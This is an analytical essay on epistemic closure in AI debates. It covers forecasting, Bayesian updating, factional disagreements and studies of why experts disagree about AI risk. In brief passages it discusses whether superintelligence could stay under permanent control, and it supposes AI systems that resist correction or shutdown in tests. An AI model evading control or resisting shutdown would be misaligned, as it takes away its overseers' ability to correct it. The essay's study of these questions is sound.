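# Epistemic closure in debates about AI: why opposed camps stop updating on evidence, and what this does to forecasts

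## What epistemic closure means and how it can be recognised

Epistemic closure occurs when members of a group no longer let outside evidence change their beliefs. The phrase entered political argument in 2010, when American conservatives were arguing about their own media, and the same worry applies to debates about artificial intelligence. People who follow AI closely see much of the same news, yet some expect catastrophe and others expect disappointment, and a striking new result often changes neither group's expectations.

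The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is a clear example. The hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers, had gone unproved for more than 150 years. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician who had worked with Anthropic's AI model Claude, released a proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

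In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry's claims, called the result amazing and then explained why it changed little. He wrote that a gifted human had steered the work for months, and that it relied on Lean and a library of formal mathematics that hundreds of people had spent years building. He added that machines can check answers in mathematics, but mostly can't in biology or business. In 2024 he had predicted that checkable methods would help mathematics more than other fields, and this result was a larger example of that.

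Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could end humanity, drew the opposite lesson in a post that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He saw the proof as the one mathematical result people had named in advance as the warning sign of dangerously capable AI. He thought its methods should carry over to anything that can be tested, including making AI better at making AI.

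Marcus and Yudkowsky reach different conclusions, but both think the method works where a machine can check the answer. Marcus focuses on how much of the world falls outside that description, while Yudkowsky focuses on AI research, which falls inside it. Neither reading is silly, and a single event cannot show whether either man has stopped updating on evidence.

A camp is a group that shares a view on a disputed question and largely trusts the same sources about it. *Doomers and boosters* (2026), an AFP guide published by eNCA, describes warring camps and a cautious middle, while Internet of Bugs' *AI Doomer Doublethink*, by a self-described sceptic, lists four factions. The concerned camp, whose opponents call them "doomers", thinks advanced AI could bring catastrophe. The sceptical camp thinks people overstate both what AI can do and its most extreme dangers. Accelerationists, who want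 AI to move faster, tend to agree with the sceptics about the danger but disagree with them about what AI can do.

### Where the phrase comes from

Julian Sanchez, a writer at the libertarian Cato Institute, first used the phrase in this sense in a blog post about the conservative movement. He wrote that conservative blogs, radio programmes and Fox News had come to define reality for their audience, who could dismiss anything that conflicted with it because it came from the liberal media. The reasoning was circular, he noted, because people judged a source to be liberal if it disagreed with the conservative media. He argued that internal critics threaten such a system more than outsiders do, because a fellow conservative with a serious objection shows that not every critic is an enemy. So the group accuses the dissenter of seeking the other side's approval and invitations to its cocktail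 parties.

A few weeks later, Sanchez explained in *A Coda on Closure* (2010) that he meant mainly a property of a system, not of the people in it. He described it as a combination of confirmation bias (the habit of favouring whatever fits one's beliefs), enough friendly outlets to make up a complete media world, and a sweeping rationale for distrusting everything outside it. Members need not be dogmatic, or even isolated from opposing views. He cited research in which frequent visitors to partisan sites were more likely than others to visit the opposing side's sites too, but he thought they read them much as an outsider reads North Korea's state news agency. He added that closure can look like open-mindedness, since people inside may readily accept outlandish new ideas as long as they come from a trusted source.

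Philosophers use "epistemic closure" for an unrelated principle about deduction, roughly that people who know something also know whatever they can see follows from it. Cohen reported in *More From the Frontlines of the Epistemic Closure Debate* (2010) that several philosophers had written in to complain about the borrowing.

Conservatives disagreed about the charge. In *‘Epistemic Closure’?* (2010), a news article on the dispute, Cohen reported that Jim Manzi, a contributing editor at *National Review*, called part of a conservative bestseller an almost perfect example of closure, and that many of his colleagues then attacked him for it. Jonah Goldberg replied that liberals had enforced closure for more than a generation. Richard Lowry, the magazine's editor, thought the quarrel itself proved how lively conservative debate was.

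In *Epistemic Closure, Technology, and the End of Distance* (2010), Sanchez granted that nobody is immune to groupthink, though he judged the right worse affected at the time. He chose not to list examples to prove this, writing in the coda that they would be redundant for people who already saw the problem and would probably not persuade the rest. That is candid, but it leaves a charge that no evidence could overturn, uncomfortably close to the fault he was describing. Anyone who accuses an AI camp of closure runs the same risk.

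### The argument over how to measure it

The journalist Ezra Klein proposed detecting epistemic closure by looking for the misinformation it produces. Representatives of both parties would agree on a set of factual questions, and pollsters would ask the public those questions repeatedly. The more closed side would get more of them wrong.

In *Measuring “epistemic closure”*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan objected that false beliefs need not come from a closed loop, since a person with fairly balanced sources can still form them, depending on how that person interprets the news. He preferred to examine whether each side's elites engage with outside information and whether their followers get political news mainly from like-minded elites.

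Nyhan's objection also applies to his own remedy. If people with varied sources can misread them, a record of what they read will not show whether they are closed. Henry Farrell, another political scientist, made essentially this point on the site Good Authority. The condition that worried Sanchez could arise among people who read only their own side or people who read both sides but give their own far more weight, and data on media consumption alone are not enough to distinguish the two. Farrell illustrated the first case with a story from Bruce Bartlett, a former Reagan official. After the *New York Times* ran an article quoting remarks that Bartlett expected to cause offence, he asked people at a conservative event what they thought of it, and all of them said they did not read the *Times*. Nyhan conceded that the existing studies missed the core of Sanchez's claim, and suggested counting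 which sources each side's magazines cite without disparaging them.

Jesse Walker (2010) argued that a snapshot of people's views can't show closure either, because one has to know where they stood three years ago and where they will stand three years from now. He first made this argument in a comment under Sanchez's post *Frum & Greenwald on Epistemic Closure* (2010), where he added that if many people are changing their minds, those who don't may become more entrenched. Closure would then fall in the population as a whole but rise in the core that remains.

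Recognising epistemic closure means watching how people respond over time to evidence that has reached them. Observers can rarely do this in politics, but they sometimes can in debates about AI, because some participants attach numbers and dates to their predictions.

### Forecasts, updates and scores

A forecast is a probability that someone gives to a stated event by a stated date, such as an 8 percent chance that someone proves the Riemann Hypothesis by the end of 2026. "AI will transform mathematics" is not a forecast in this sense, because it gives no probability or date.

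A person's prior is the probability they give a claim before taking in a piece of evidence, their posterior is the probability they give it afterwards, and the update is the change between the two. There was a large update in the week of the Riemann proof, on the open question of P versus NP, which asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. On markets where people bet money on events, the price implied a 5 percent chance that someone would settle the question before 2028. A week later, according to a post that Mowshowitz quoted, it implied more than 50 percent. Mowshowitz called this an overreaction, although he also thought the old price had been too low. People who are open to evidence can still update too far, which is a mistake just as failing to update is.

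Resolution is the ruling on whether the event happened, under criteria fixed in advance. The Riemann proof had an unusually good one. Eight days before Alpöge's release, a blog on formal mathematics had listed four criteria for trusting such a proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities checked them and confirmed that the formal statement is the Riemann Hypothesis, that the code compiles, that it proves exactly that statement, and that several independent checking programs accept the proof. Marcus and Yudkowsky could therefore argue only about what the result meant. "AI is becoming dangerous" has no such criteria, so a person can hold or reject it almost regardless of what happens.

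The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. Mowshowitz reproduced a forecast in which Claude gave 0.05 percent to a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis within a 40-day window. The proof came, so the forecast scored (0.0005 − 1)², or about 0.999, nearly the worst possible. Someone who had said 10 percent would have scored 0.81. If no proof had come, Claude would have scored almost 0 and the other forecaster 0.01.

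Does that make 0.05 percent a foolish number? A single miss cannot settle it. If events of this kind happen with frequency *p*, and a forecaster always says *q*, the average score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

No forecaster can reduce the last term. The term before it vanishes when *q* equals *p*, so people do best by reporting what they actually believe. The formula also gives the break-even point between two forecasts, which lies halfway between them. Saying 10 percent beats saying 0.05 percent only if such surprises come more than about one time in twenty, and it takes a long record to find that out. (Claude's worst error, on Mowshowitz's account, lay elsewhere: it failed to consider that someone might be asking because the proof already existed.)

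Superforecasters are generalists who have made unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments. Their reputation comes from their results on many resolved questions, not from expertise in the subject at hand. It is much harder to say how far that record carries over to questions that will not resolve for decades, including many about AI.

### Three signs of closure

These tools let observers look for closure without guessing at anyone's motives. Three signs of closure are barely updating on evidence that both sides had agreed was relevant, dismissing sources because of their affiliation, and habitually reading every outcome as confirmation.

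It matters a great deal whether someone agreed beforehand that an event would count as evidence. Marcus does not accept that success in mathematics tells us much about medicine or business, so his not changing his view after the Riemann proof shows little. It would show more if a sceptic had said, "I am at 10 percent, and I would go to 30 if this happened", and then went only to 11, because anyone could check the 19-point shortfall. Nyhan (2021), in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, found an emerging consensus among researchers that corrections usually improve people's accuracy at least somewhat, and that earlier work and press coverage had exaggerated how often they backfire. His subject was political misperception, so this is only a rough baseline for forecasts, but a group that barely moves across several agreed tests would need explaining.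 One possible explanation is that people neglect to update their forecasts. Just before the proof, forecasters on the website Metaculus still expected it around 2035, and Mowshowitz cautioned that many of them do not keep their numbers current.

Affiliation is harder to judge because it is sometimes a good reason for doubt, as when a company describes its own product. Dismissing a claim because of its source's affiliation is a sign of closure when people do it without examining the claim, or when they infer the affiliation from the disagreement, as in the circle that Sanchez noticed. This can happen on both sides of the AI debate. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Tyler Johnston (2026) described social media accounts that accused people who warn about AI of running a paid influence campaign. He defended those people by tracing much of the accusation to industry insiders and political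 groups with motives of their own. He granted that well-funded groups are promoting concern about AI risk and that any powerful interest deserves scepticism. Each side may well be right about the other's money, but that would not show whether the warnings are true.

Sanchez explained how people come to read every outcome as confirmation. A false claim passes through four or five friendly outlets and so seems to have several confirmations. By the time outsiders debunk it, people take the debunking as further evidence of the outsiders' bias. Support and refutation then both strengthen belief in the claim, which probability theory forbids. A person's prior must equal the average of their possible posteriors, weighted by how likely each outcome seems beforehand. For example, someone who is at 40 percent, thinks a test is equally likely to succeed or fail, and would move to 50 percent on a success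 must move to 30 percent on a failure.

The steps need not be equal, though. If the same person thought success 90 percent likely, a success might move them only to 42 percent, while a failure would have to move them down to 22. This makes the sign easy to misapply. When OpenAI's GPT-5 arrived with bugs and many users thought it a step backward, Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* described an apparent threat to the foundations of the concerned camp's case, though the camp, according to the headline, was undeterred. That is defensible if its members had thought a weak release quite likely, because they then needed to lower their confidence only slightly. Marcus can make a similar defence about the Riemann proof, since his 2024 prediction made a success in mathematics less surprising to him than one elsewhere. Neither defence works indefinitely. A camp that lowers its confidence slightly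 or not at all after each disappointment, and raises it a lot after each success, has to explain why it expected the disappointments so confidently.

These signs are different from disagreement, which can last even when both sides update correctly. If two people put a claim at 2 percent and 40 percent, and then see evidence that both consider twice as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, correct updating takes them to about 4 and 57 percent. The gap between them grows from 38 points to 53, and an observer who looked only at the gap might conclude that they had ignored the evidence. A camp's average can also mislead, because when its most persuadable members leave, the rest look more stubborn even if none of them has become more so. Observers therefore have to follow the same people from one forecast to the next, including those who leave the camp.

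## What the AI camps disagree about

How much a camp should update on a piece of evidence depends on what it disputes. Evidence that AI is improving quickly should matter a lot to people who doubted that it would, and much less to people who expected the improvement and doubt only that AI is dangerous. Words like "sceptic" and "doomer" blur this difference because people use them in at least four disputes: how capable AI will become, how soon, how dangerous it will be, and which harms matter most.

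### The factions

Michel Justen wrote *A guide to the AI tribes* for journalists new to the subject. It sorts the people who argue about AI into groups that share beliefs, a sense of camaraderie, and institutions such as conferences, funders and online forums. Justen discloses that his employer takes money from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which has put more than $530 million into reducing the risks of advanced AI. His account stops in December 2025, nine months before eNCA published its guide.

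The concerned camp began among technology enthusiasts. In the late 1990s Yudkowsky belonged to the Extropians, a mailing list of people who hoped technology would let humanity outgrow its limits, and he wanted superhuman AI as fast as possible. By 2001 he was working on how to make such a system benevolent, but he never found a satisfactory answer. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, published a harsh critique of Yudkowsky's institute in 2012, and four years later his organisation made the risks of advanced AI an official focus of its grants. Two of the camp's most influential figures therefore joined it after changing their minds, though this doesn't show that they would do so again.

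Members of this camp now argue among themselves about Anthropic, which seven senior OpenAI staff left to found in 2021, reportedly because they worried about safety. People close to Yudkowsky tend to call the company a hypocrite for building what it warns against. People close to Open Philanthropy tend to see it as a cautious company that can study the most advanced systems, push its rivals towards better standards and warn governments if something goes wrong. Both groups expect powerful AI within about a decade and fear that it will end badly. They disagree about strategy, so evidence about what AI can do would do little to settle the dispute.

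The ethics and bias group, whose best-known figure is the researcher Timnit Gebru, disagrees with the concerned camp about which harms matter. It formed in the mid-2010s around findings such as racial bias in facial recognition. Justen thinks it has since merged into a broader left-leaning coalition that also objects to AI's use of water, energy and copyrighted work. When warnings of extinction filled the news in 2023, members of the ethics and bias group asked why speculative dangers were getting more attention than present ones.

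Accelerationists object that lives will be lost to delay and that regulation gives power to governments and established companies. The group Justen calls the Tech Right adopted many of their ideas, and it had the most influence on AI policy in the Trump administration when he wrote. Its rivals there, the populists around Steve Bannon, worried about jobs, children and religious values. The best-known version of the sceptical view comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who think AI will transform society as electricity and the internet did, without becoming a superintelligence. Justen doesn't count their supporters as a tribe because nobody holds conferences or lobbies politicians for the idea.

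These groups form odd alliances. In July 2025 allies of the Tech Right tried to stop American states from regulating AI, but the Senate rejected the measure 99 to 1. Its opponents included Bannon and the Republican senators Josh Hawley and Rand Paul, as well as Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren. They had very different ideas about what AI would do, so a person's stance on a bill is a poor guide to their forecasts.

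### Whether AI will transform society at all

Accelerationists and the concerned camp disagree about whether advanced AI will be wonderful or terrible, but both expect it to change almost everything. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, call people who expect this "transformationalists" and contrast them with sceptics, who reject that expectation. Strong transformationalists think the change is inevitable, while weak ones think it likely. Weak sceptics are willing to make long-range predictions about technology but expect slower growth, and strong sceptics think such predictions are not worth making.

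Fisher and Severini argue that the two sides differ over three questions that technical expertise cannot settle. One is whether intelligence can exist outside biology and, if so, whether anyone could recognise it. Philosophers such as John Searle have argued that it cannot exist outside biology. Someone who agrees with Searle can watch a machine pass any test and conclude that it has only imitated intelligence.

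The camps also disagree about how far back and how far ahead a prediction should look. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, traces a single accelerating trend from the Big Bang to a merger of human and machine intelligence in the mid-2040s. The economist Daron Acemoglu limited his estimate of AI's effects to the next ten years. Evidence that seems decisive on one of these timescales may be irrelevant on the other.

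The camps also disagree about whether innovation will speed up, hold steady or slow down. Innovations remove bottlenecks, but a more complex economy also produces new ones, and the outcome depends on whether innovations or bottlenecks grow faster. Kurzweil expects innovations to outpace bottlenecks by a widening margin. Sceptics can point to a 2020 estimate by Bloom and co-authors that research productivity halves about every 13 years.

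Kurzweil's long dispute with Theodore Modis, a forecaster whose data he had used, shows why the growth question is so hard to settle. Kurzweil sees exponential growth in the record of technology. Modis sees the middle of an S-curve, which rises slowly, then fast, and then levels off near a ceiling. Suppose that *x* is the value an exponential curve has reached by some date, and that *L* is the ceiling. An S-curve of the standard kind (the logistic) with the same early growth has then reached

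$$\frac{x}{1 + x/L}$$

When *x* is 1 percent of the ceiling, the two curves differ by about 1 percent, which is too little to detect in most historical data. The S-curve does not fall to half the exponential value until *x* equals *L*. The likelihood ratio of early data, which is their probability on one view divided by their probability on the other, is therefore close to 1, and neither man has much reason to change his view.

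Fisher and Severini go too far, however, when they write that the answers are "not liable to scientific proof". Modis once fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at around 72 percent. He offered the figure only as an illustration, but later data could still test it, and American use is now about 92 percent. Evidence may not be able to answer the question about biology, but it can answer the one about growth, though this can take decades.

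### What powerful AI would do to the economy

People who agree about how capable AI will become can still disagree about its effects. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey designed to separate disagreement about capabilities from disagreement about effects. Between October 2025 and February 2026, economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public forecast the American economy in 2030 and 2050. They then repeated these forecasts for three scenarios, in which AI progress by 2030 was slow, moderate or rapid, and gave each scenario a probability. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, while in the rapid one it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

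Karger and colleagues then measured where the spread in the forecasts came from. They relied on a standard identity. If *Y* is the outcome (say, growth in 2030) and *S* is the scenario, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid S)] + \mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{E}[Y \mid S])$$

The first term after the equals sign is the spread that remains once the scenario is known, and the last term is the spread from not knowing which scenario will occur. Each term splits further into the uncertainty individual forecasters report and the disagreement between them. For economists' forecasts of GDP growth in 2030, the shares were as follows.

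| Source of the spread | Each economist's own uncertainty | Disagreement between economists |
|---|---|---|
| Growth within a given scenario | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| Which scenario will occur | 4.9% | 0.3% |

Most of the spread in growth forecasts comes from uncertainty, and nearly all the actual disagreement is about how AI of a given ability would affect growth. The same is true of the other economic measures, and Karger and colleagues reach the same conclusion about experts generally. Their finding contradicts that of Tom Cunningham, who compared forecasts of AI and growth in 2025 and concluded that people disagreed about how capable AI would become rather than about its economic effects.

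Economists do disagree about the pace of AI, despite the 0.3 percent. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario a probability below 17 percent, and another quarter put it at 60 percent or more. This disagreement has little effect on their growth forecasts, because most of them think that even rapid progress would add little to growth by 2030. Their median forecasts were 2.0 percent a year in the slow scenario, 2.6 in the moderate and 3.3 in the rapid. An economist who gives the rapid scenario a probability of 20 percent rather than 7 should therefore expect only about 0.1 or 0.2 of a percentage point more growth. Their forecasts for the rapid scenario itself differed much more, with the middle half running from 2.9 to 4.5 percent.

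Two weaknesses in the survey affect the dispute with Cunningham. Each scenario combines mental and physical abilities, so two people may picture quite different machines under the same label, and some disagreement about AI would then look like disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think this effect is small, because respondents described the scenarios in broadly similar ways in their written explanations. They also concede that their sample may have missed the people in the industry who expect the fastest progress. Cunningham could therefore be right about how much those people's views differ from everyone else's, while Karger and colleagues are right about economists.

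Karger and colleagues also compared their respondents with a separate panel that answered in February 2026. The panel gave the rapid scenario higher probabilities, but its economic forecasts were little different. Because the panel was made up of different people, the comparison cannot show that anyone updated. It does suggest that opinion about AI's abilities can shift a good deal without a similar shift in opinion about the economy.

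### Where arguments about danger part ways

Nobody can check forecasts of extinction against past figures, as economists can with forecasts of growth, so *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) studies the arguments people give. It covers 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview series that often features AI researchers and executives, from April 2018 to March 2026. Language models summarised what each guest had said about AI's risks and effects, then broke the summaries into conclusions and their supporting premises. Two models did each task independently, and a third compared their work with the source and made the final decision.

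Koçak and colleagues sorted premises into five types:

- **Factual:** what is or was the case.
- **Forecast:** what will happen.
- **Causal:** what leads to what.
- **Evaluative:** what is good or bad.
- **Definitional:** what a word covers.

About three-quarters of the guests' conclusions rested on at least one unspoken premise, which the models filled in on the assumption that each argument was meant to be coherent. Speakers left value judgements unspoken most often, about 42 percent of the time.

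This produced 1,943 conclusions, of which 209 concerned extinction or similar catastrophes (87 optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral). Koçak and colleagues paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one and dropped the pairs in which one person held both, leaving 9,182 pairs. The models classified the two conclusions as inconsistent with each other in 82 percent of these pairs. They then looked for the premises that clashed, and marked a clash as a "root" if it would remain after the others were resolved.

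The arguments of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, illustrate this. LeCun concludes that people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI and can manage them through gradual development. He gives three separate arguments. First, he forecasts that people will have AI assistants at least as clever as any AI that tries to manipulate them, and claims that these assistants will block the attempts much as a spam filter does. Second, he argues that new technologies have always led to countermeasures. Third, he argues that breakthroughs spread too fast for anyone to gain a lasting advantage.

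Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence, and he compares such a guarantee to a perpetual motion machine. The guarantee would require the most complex software ever written to run without a single bug for a century or more, while the system rewrites itself and hostile people interfere with it. Formal verification, in which a computer checks a proof that software behaves as intended, can approach certainty but never reach it, and he adds that an existential risk allows no second chance.

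LeCun and Yampolskiy agree about the current state of the technology, and neither thinks extinction acceptable. The models identified three sources of their disagreement. The two men make different forecasts about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace. They disagree about the causal question of whether many well-behaved AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable. They also disagree about whether the history of countermeasures applies to a risk that allows no recovery. The models labelled this last disagreement factual, but neither man disputes the history, and no new fact about today's AI would settle whether it applies to a new case.

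For each type of premise, Koçak and colleagues compared its share of root clashes with its share of premises across all the pairs. If people disagreed equally about every type, the two shares would match. The debate over jobs contrasts with the one over extinction.

| Type of premise | Extinction: share of premises | Extinction: share of root clashes | Jobs: share of premises | Jobs: share of root clashes |
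|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% | 29.0% | 37.8% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% | 33.8% | 7.5% |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% | 15.8% | 6.7% |

Factual claims make up the largest share of what both sides say about extinction, but only a fifth of what they disagree about. Two-thirds of the disagreement is about causes and forecasts. Researchers who spent months bringing opposed forecasters together similarly attributed the dispute to different models of how the world works rather than to moral conflict. In debates about AI companionship, however, forecasts make up no larger a share of the disagreement than of the premises, and people seem to argue more about what counts as genuine human connection, although the sample is too small to be sure.

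The evidence comes from one podcast, whose host chose the guests. The thousands of pairs were all generated from 209 conclusions, so there are far fewer independent opinions than the totals suggest, though Koçak and colleagues allowed for this in their margins of error. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they were working from summaries that models had written, and models also judged which premises clashed. The most important limit is that the method captures only what people say in public. A guest who dislikes the technology industry may talk entirely about causes and forecasts, so the figures cannot rule out that values affect what people believe. They also cannot show which clashes are cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change a person's view of the larger dispute, because only that person can say.

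Koçak and colleagues think each kind of disagreement needs its own remedy. Time can settle disagreements about forecasts, research can narrow those about causes, and those about definitions or values need translation or negotiation. They warn that disagreements now rooted in forecasts and causes could become conflicts of identity, which would be much harder to resolve with evidence.

### How much one new result should change

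A record score on a test of AI ability would be evidence of how fast AI is improving, so it might shift LeCun's and Yampolskiy's forecasts about whether safety measures can keep pace. It would do almost nothing to settle whether good AI systems could contain a bad one, or whether a failure would be final. The Riemann proof is slightly more relevant to their argument because it shows that computers can check reasoning on an enormous scale. But Yampolskiy's doubt is about systems that rewrite themselves, and a proof doesn't change after someone has checked it.

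A reasonable update can be small. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that two people agree that an AI catastrophe requires three things: AI far more capable than people, a loss of control over it, and no way to recover. Both put the first at 50 percent. The sceptic puts the second at 10 percent if the first happens, and the third at 20 percent if the first two do, which makes the chance of catastrophe 1 percent. The concerned person puts them at 60 and 80 percent, which makes it 24 percent. Both then see a striking result and raise the first figure to 70 percent. The sceptic's forecast rises from 1 percent to 1.4 percent, and the concerned person's from 24 percent to about 34 percent.

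An observer who saw only the sceptic's final number would suspect a closed mind, although the sceptic conceded as much about AI's abilities as the other person did. The concerned camp can be misjudged in the same way, because someone who already put the first figure at 95 percent has almost no room to raise it after a success.

Sceptics who use this defence, saying that new abilities hardly affect their view because they doubt the loss of control, should be able to name evidence that would raise their estimate of that risk, such as repeated failures to correct or shut down an AI system in realistic tests. Concerned people should be able to name successes that would lower theirs. Anyone who cannot name such evidence is resting their whole case on premises that no result could change.

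Camps that base their views on what happens to jobs will also have much less excuse for not updating. Forecasts account for nearly half of the root clashes in that argument, and the American government publishes figures for employment and labour force participation every month. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues, for example, expected 61 percent of American adults to be in the labour force at the start of 2030, or 59.3 percent if AI progress is rapid. Those forecasts can be checked against the published figures.

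## When the same evidence leaves two people further apart

The two people who started at 2 and 40 percent ended up further apart although both updated correctly. Bayes' rule, which determines how much evidence should change a belief, allows this to happen in other ways too. But it also rules some things out, and an observer needs to know what they are to identify a closed camp.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

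The rule is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 25 percent is odds of 1 to 3, and 50 percent is odds of 1 to 1. If *H* is the claim and *E* is the evidence, then

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)}$$

The left side is the odds after the evidence, the last fraction is the odds before it, and the fraction between them is the likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of exactly 1 should leave them unchanged, however dramatic the evidence is.

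Suppose two people see evidence that is three times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe this century as if it won't. The sceptic starts at 0.1 percent, or odds of 1 to 999, and moves to 3 to 999, which is 0.3 percent. The concerned person starts at 25 percent, or 1 to 3, and moves to 3 to 3, which is 50 percent. Both have tripled their odds, so both have updated correctly, but the gap between their forecasts has grown from about 25 percentage points to about 50.

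The gap would eventually close if such evidence kept coming. After seven independent pieces of the same strength, the sceptic would be at 69 percent and the concerned person at 99.9 percent. The pieces have to be independent, so seven articles about one result count as one piece.

### When people trust a source differently

The sceptic and the concerned person moved in the same direction. People move in opposite directions when they disagree about the likelihood ratio, often because they trust the source differently.

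Take two readers who both give 50 percent to the claim that AI will do most office work by 2035. A company then announces a record score on a test of office tasks. The readers agree about how probable such an announcement would be in each of four situations:

| | If the claim is true | If the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Company reports are reliable | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Company reports are hype | 0.3 | 0.6 |

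The bottom row reflects a suspicion that companies need an impressive number more when their products are struggling. The readers disagree only about which row applies. The trusting reader is 90 percent sure that company reports are reliable, so for this reader the probability of the score is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75 if the claim is true and 0.24 if it is false. The ratio is about 3.1, and the forecast rises to 76 percent. The wary reader is only 20 percent sure, so the same calculation gives 0.40 and 0.52. The ratio is about 0.77, and the forecast falls to 43 percent. With these numbers, anyone more than one-third sure that the reports are reliable should raise their forecast, and anyone less sure should lower it.

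Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, worked out when probability theory allows this kind of movement, which psychologists had often treated as proof of irrationality. They considered people who agree about how everything in a problem is connected and differ only in their starting beliefs. If other factors can influence the evidence only through the disputed claim, these people must move in the same direction. If some factor influences the evidence by another route, as the company's honesty does here, they can move in opposite directions. This does not require carefully chosen probabilities. When Jern and colleagues filled them in at random, between 5 and 12 percent of their simulated pairs moved further apart.

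The same evidence can also move people further apart when they agree on how reliable its source is. In another of their examples, a patient has one of four diseases, L1, L2, Y1 or Y2, and the treatment depends only on whether it is an L disease or a Y disease. Two doctors agree that a test names the right disease 70 percent of the time. The first doctor gives L1 a probability of 5 percent, Y1 40 percent, and the two Y diseases together 65 percent. The second doctor's probabilities are the same with L and Y swapped. One test result then names L1 and another names Y1. They can't both be right, and the first doctor has good reason to doubt the one that names L1, which this doctor already thought unlikely, so the first doctor's confidence in a Y disease rises from 65 to 82 percent. The second doctor's confidence in an L disease rises by the same amount.

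Jern and colleagues gave 417 people a version of this problem. Some saw results that should have made them surer of their first diagnosis, others saw results that should have made them less sure, and a control group saw results that should have changed nothing. When participants first had to say which test was more likely to be accurate, 43 percent of those who should have become surer did so, compared with 22 percent of the control group. Of those who should have become less sure, 63 percent did, compared with 39 percent of the control group. Without that prompt, the groups differed in the same direction, but the most common response was to become less sure, even among people who should have become surer. The structure of the problem therefore influenced people's responses, but many still got it wrong.

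The same analysis shows how participants in a famous experiment could have reasoned soundly even though mixed studies of the death penalty hardened the views of both sides. Suppose participants thought that researchers tend to find what they expect, and that most researchers disagreed with them. Using Jern and colleagues' figures, a supporter who was 80 percent sure that the penalty deters crime should become about 88 percent sure after seeing one study on each side, and an opponent who was 20 percent sure should drop to about 12 percent. Nobody knows whether the participants thought this way, and Jern and colleagues claim only that the results can't rule it out. *Rational Irrationality* applied similar models to experimental data on beliefs about climate change, to identify which factors make people's beliefs diverge.

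More evidence of the same kind may not help. *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* reports that ideally rational people can move further apart even when they share an endless stream of evidence. A change to the table shows one way this can happen. Suppose that companies which hype their results announce records 80 percent of the time when the claim is false, the same rate as reliable companies when it is true. After hundreds of announcements, four-fifths of them records, both readers will know that either the claim is true and the company is reliable, or the claim is false and the company hypes its results. Further announcements can't help them decide between the two. The trusting reader's confidence in the claim will settle at 90 percent and the wary reader's at 20, although both started at 50. They need a different kind of evidence, such as tests that the company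 does not run.

### Reading unwelcome evidence more closely

The readers and doctors in these examples gave all the evidence the same attention, which people rarely do. In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), Kelly asked whether it can be reasonable to examine unwelcome evidence more closely than welcome evidence.

Kelly began with a worse habit, based on a puzzle from the philosopher Saul Kripke. People who believe something can infer that any evidence against it must be misleading, and so decide to ignore that evidence. Kelly objects that their beliefs then depend on the order in which they learn things. For example, someone with no opinion might consult two equally reliable experts who disagree, believe the first, and dismiss the second. Consulting them in the reverse order would have led this person to the opposite view.

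The objection also applies to people who merely give contrary evidence less weight. Starting from 50 percent, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 takes a person to 80 percent, and evidence with a ratio of 1/4 brings them back to 50 percent. Someone who discounts the contrary evidence to a ratio of 1/2 ends at 67 percent. If the same two pieces had arrived in reverse order, that person would have discounted the other piece and ended at 33 percent.

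Laboratory studies suggest that people seldom ignore unwelcome evidence in this way. They spend more time on it than on welcome evidence, and often find real faults in it. Kelly illustrates the difference with Cebes, a character in one of Plato's dialogues, who doubts that people have immortal souls and hears Socrates argue that they do. In one version, Cebes decides that the argument must be flawed because he thinks its conclusion is false. In the other, his doubt makes him study the argument until he finds a real ambiguity in it. His doubt led him to the ambiguity, but the ambiguity is his reason for rejecting the argument, and it would be just as good a reason for someone who agreed with Socrates.

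People also look harder for other explanations of facts they dislike. A sceptic who hears that an AI system has passed a difficult exam may ask whether the questions were in its training data. An enthusiast who reads that programmers worked no faster with AI may ask whether they were using an old model. If the explanation is plausible, the evidence supports the original conclusion less strongly, and the person who found the explanation should update less than someone who saw the same evidence but never looked for one.

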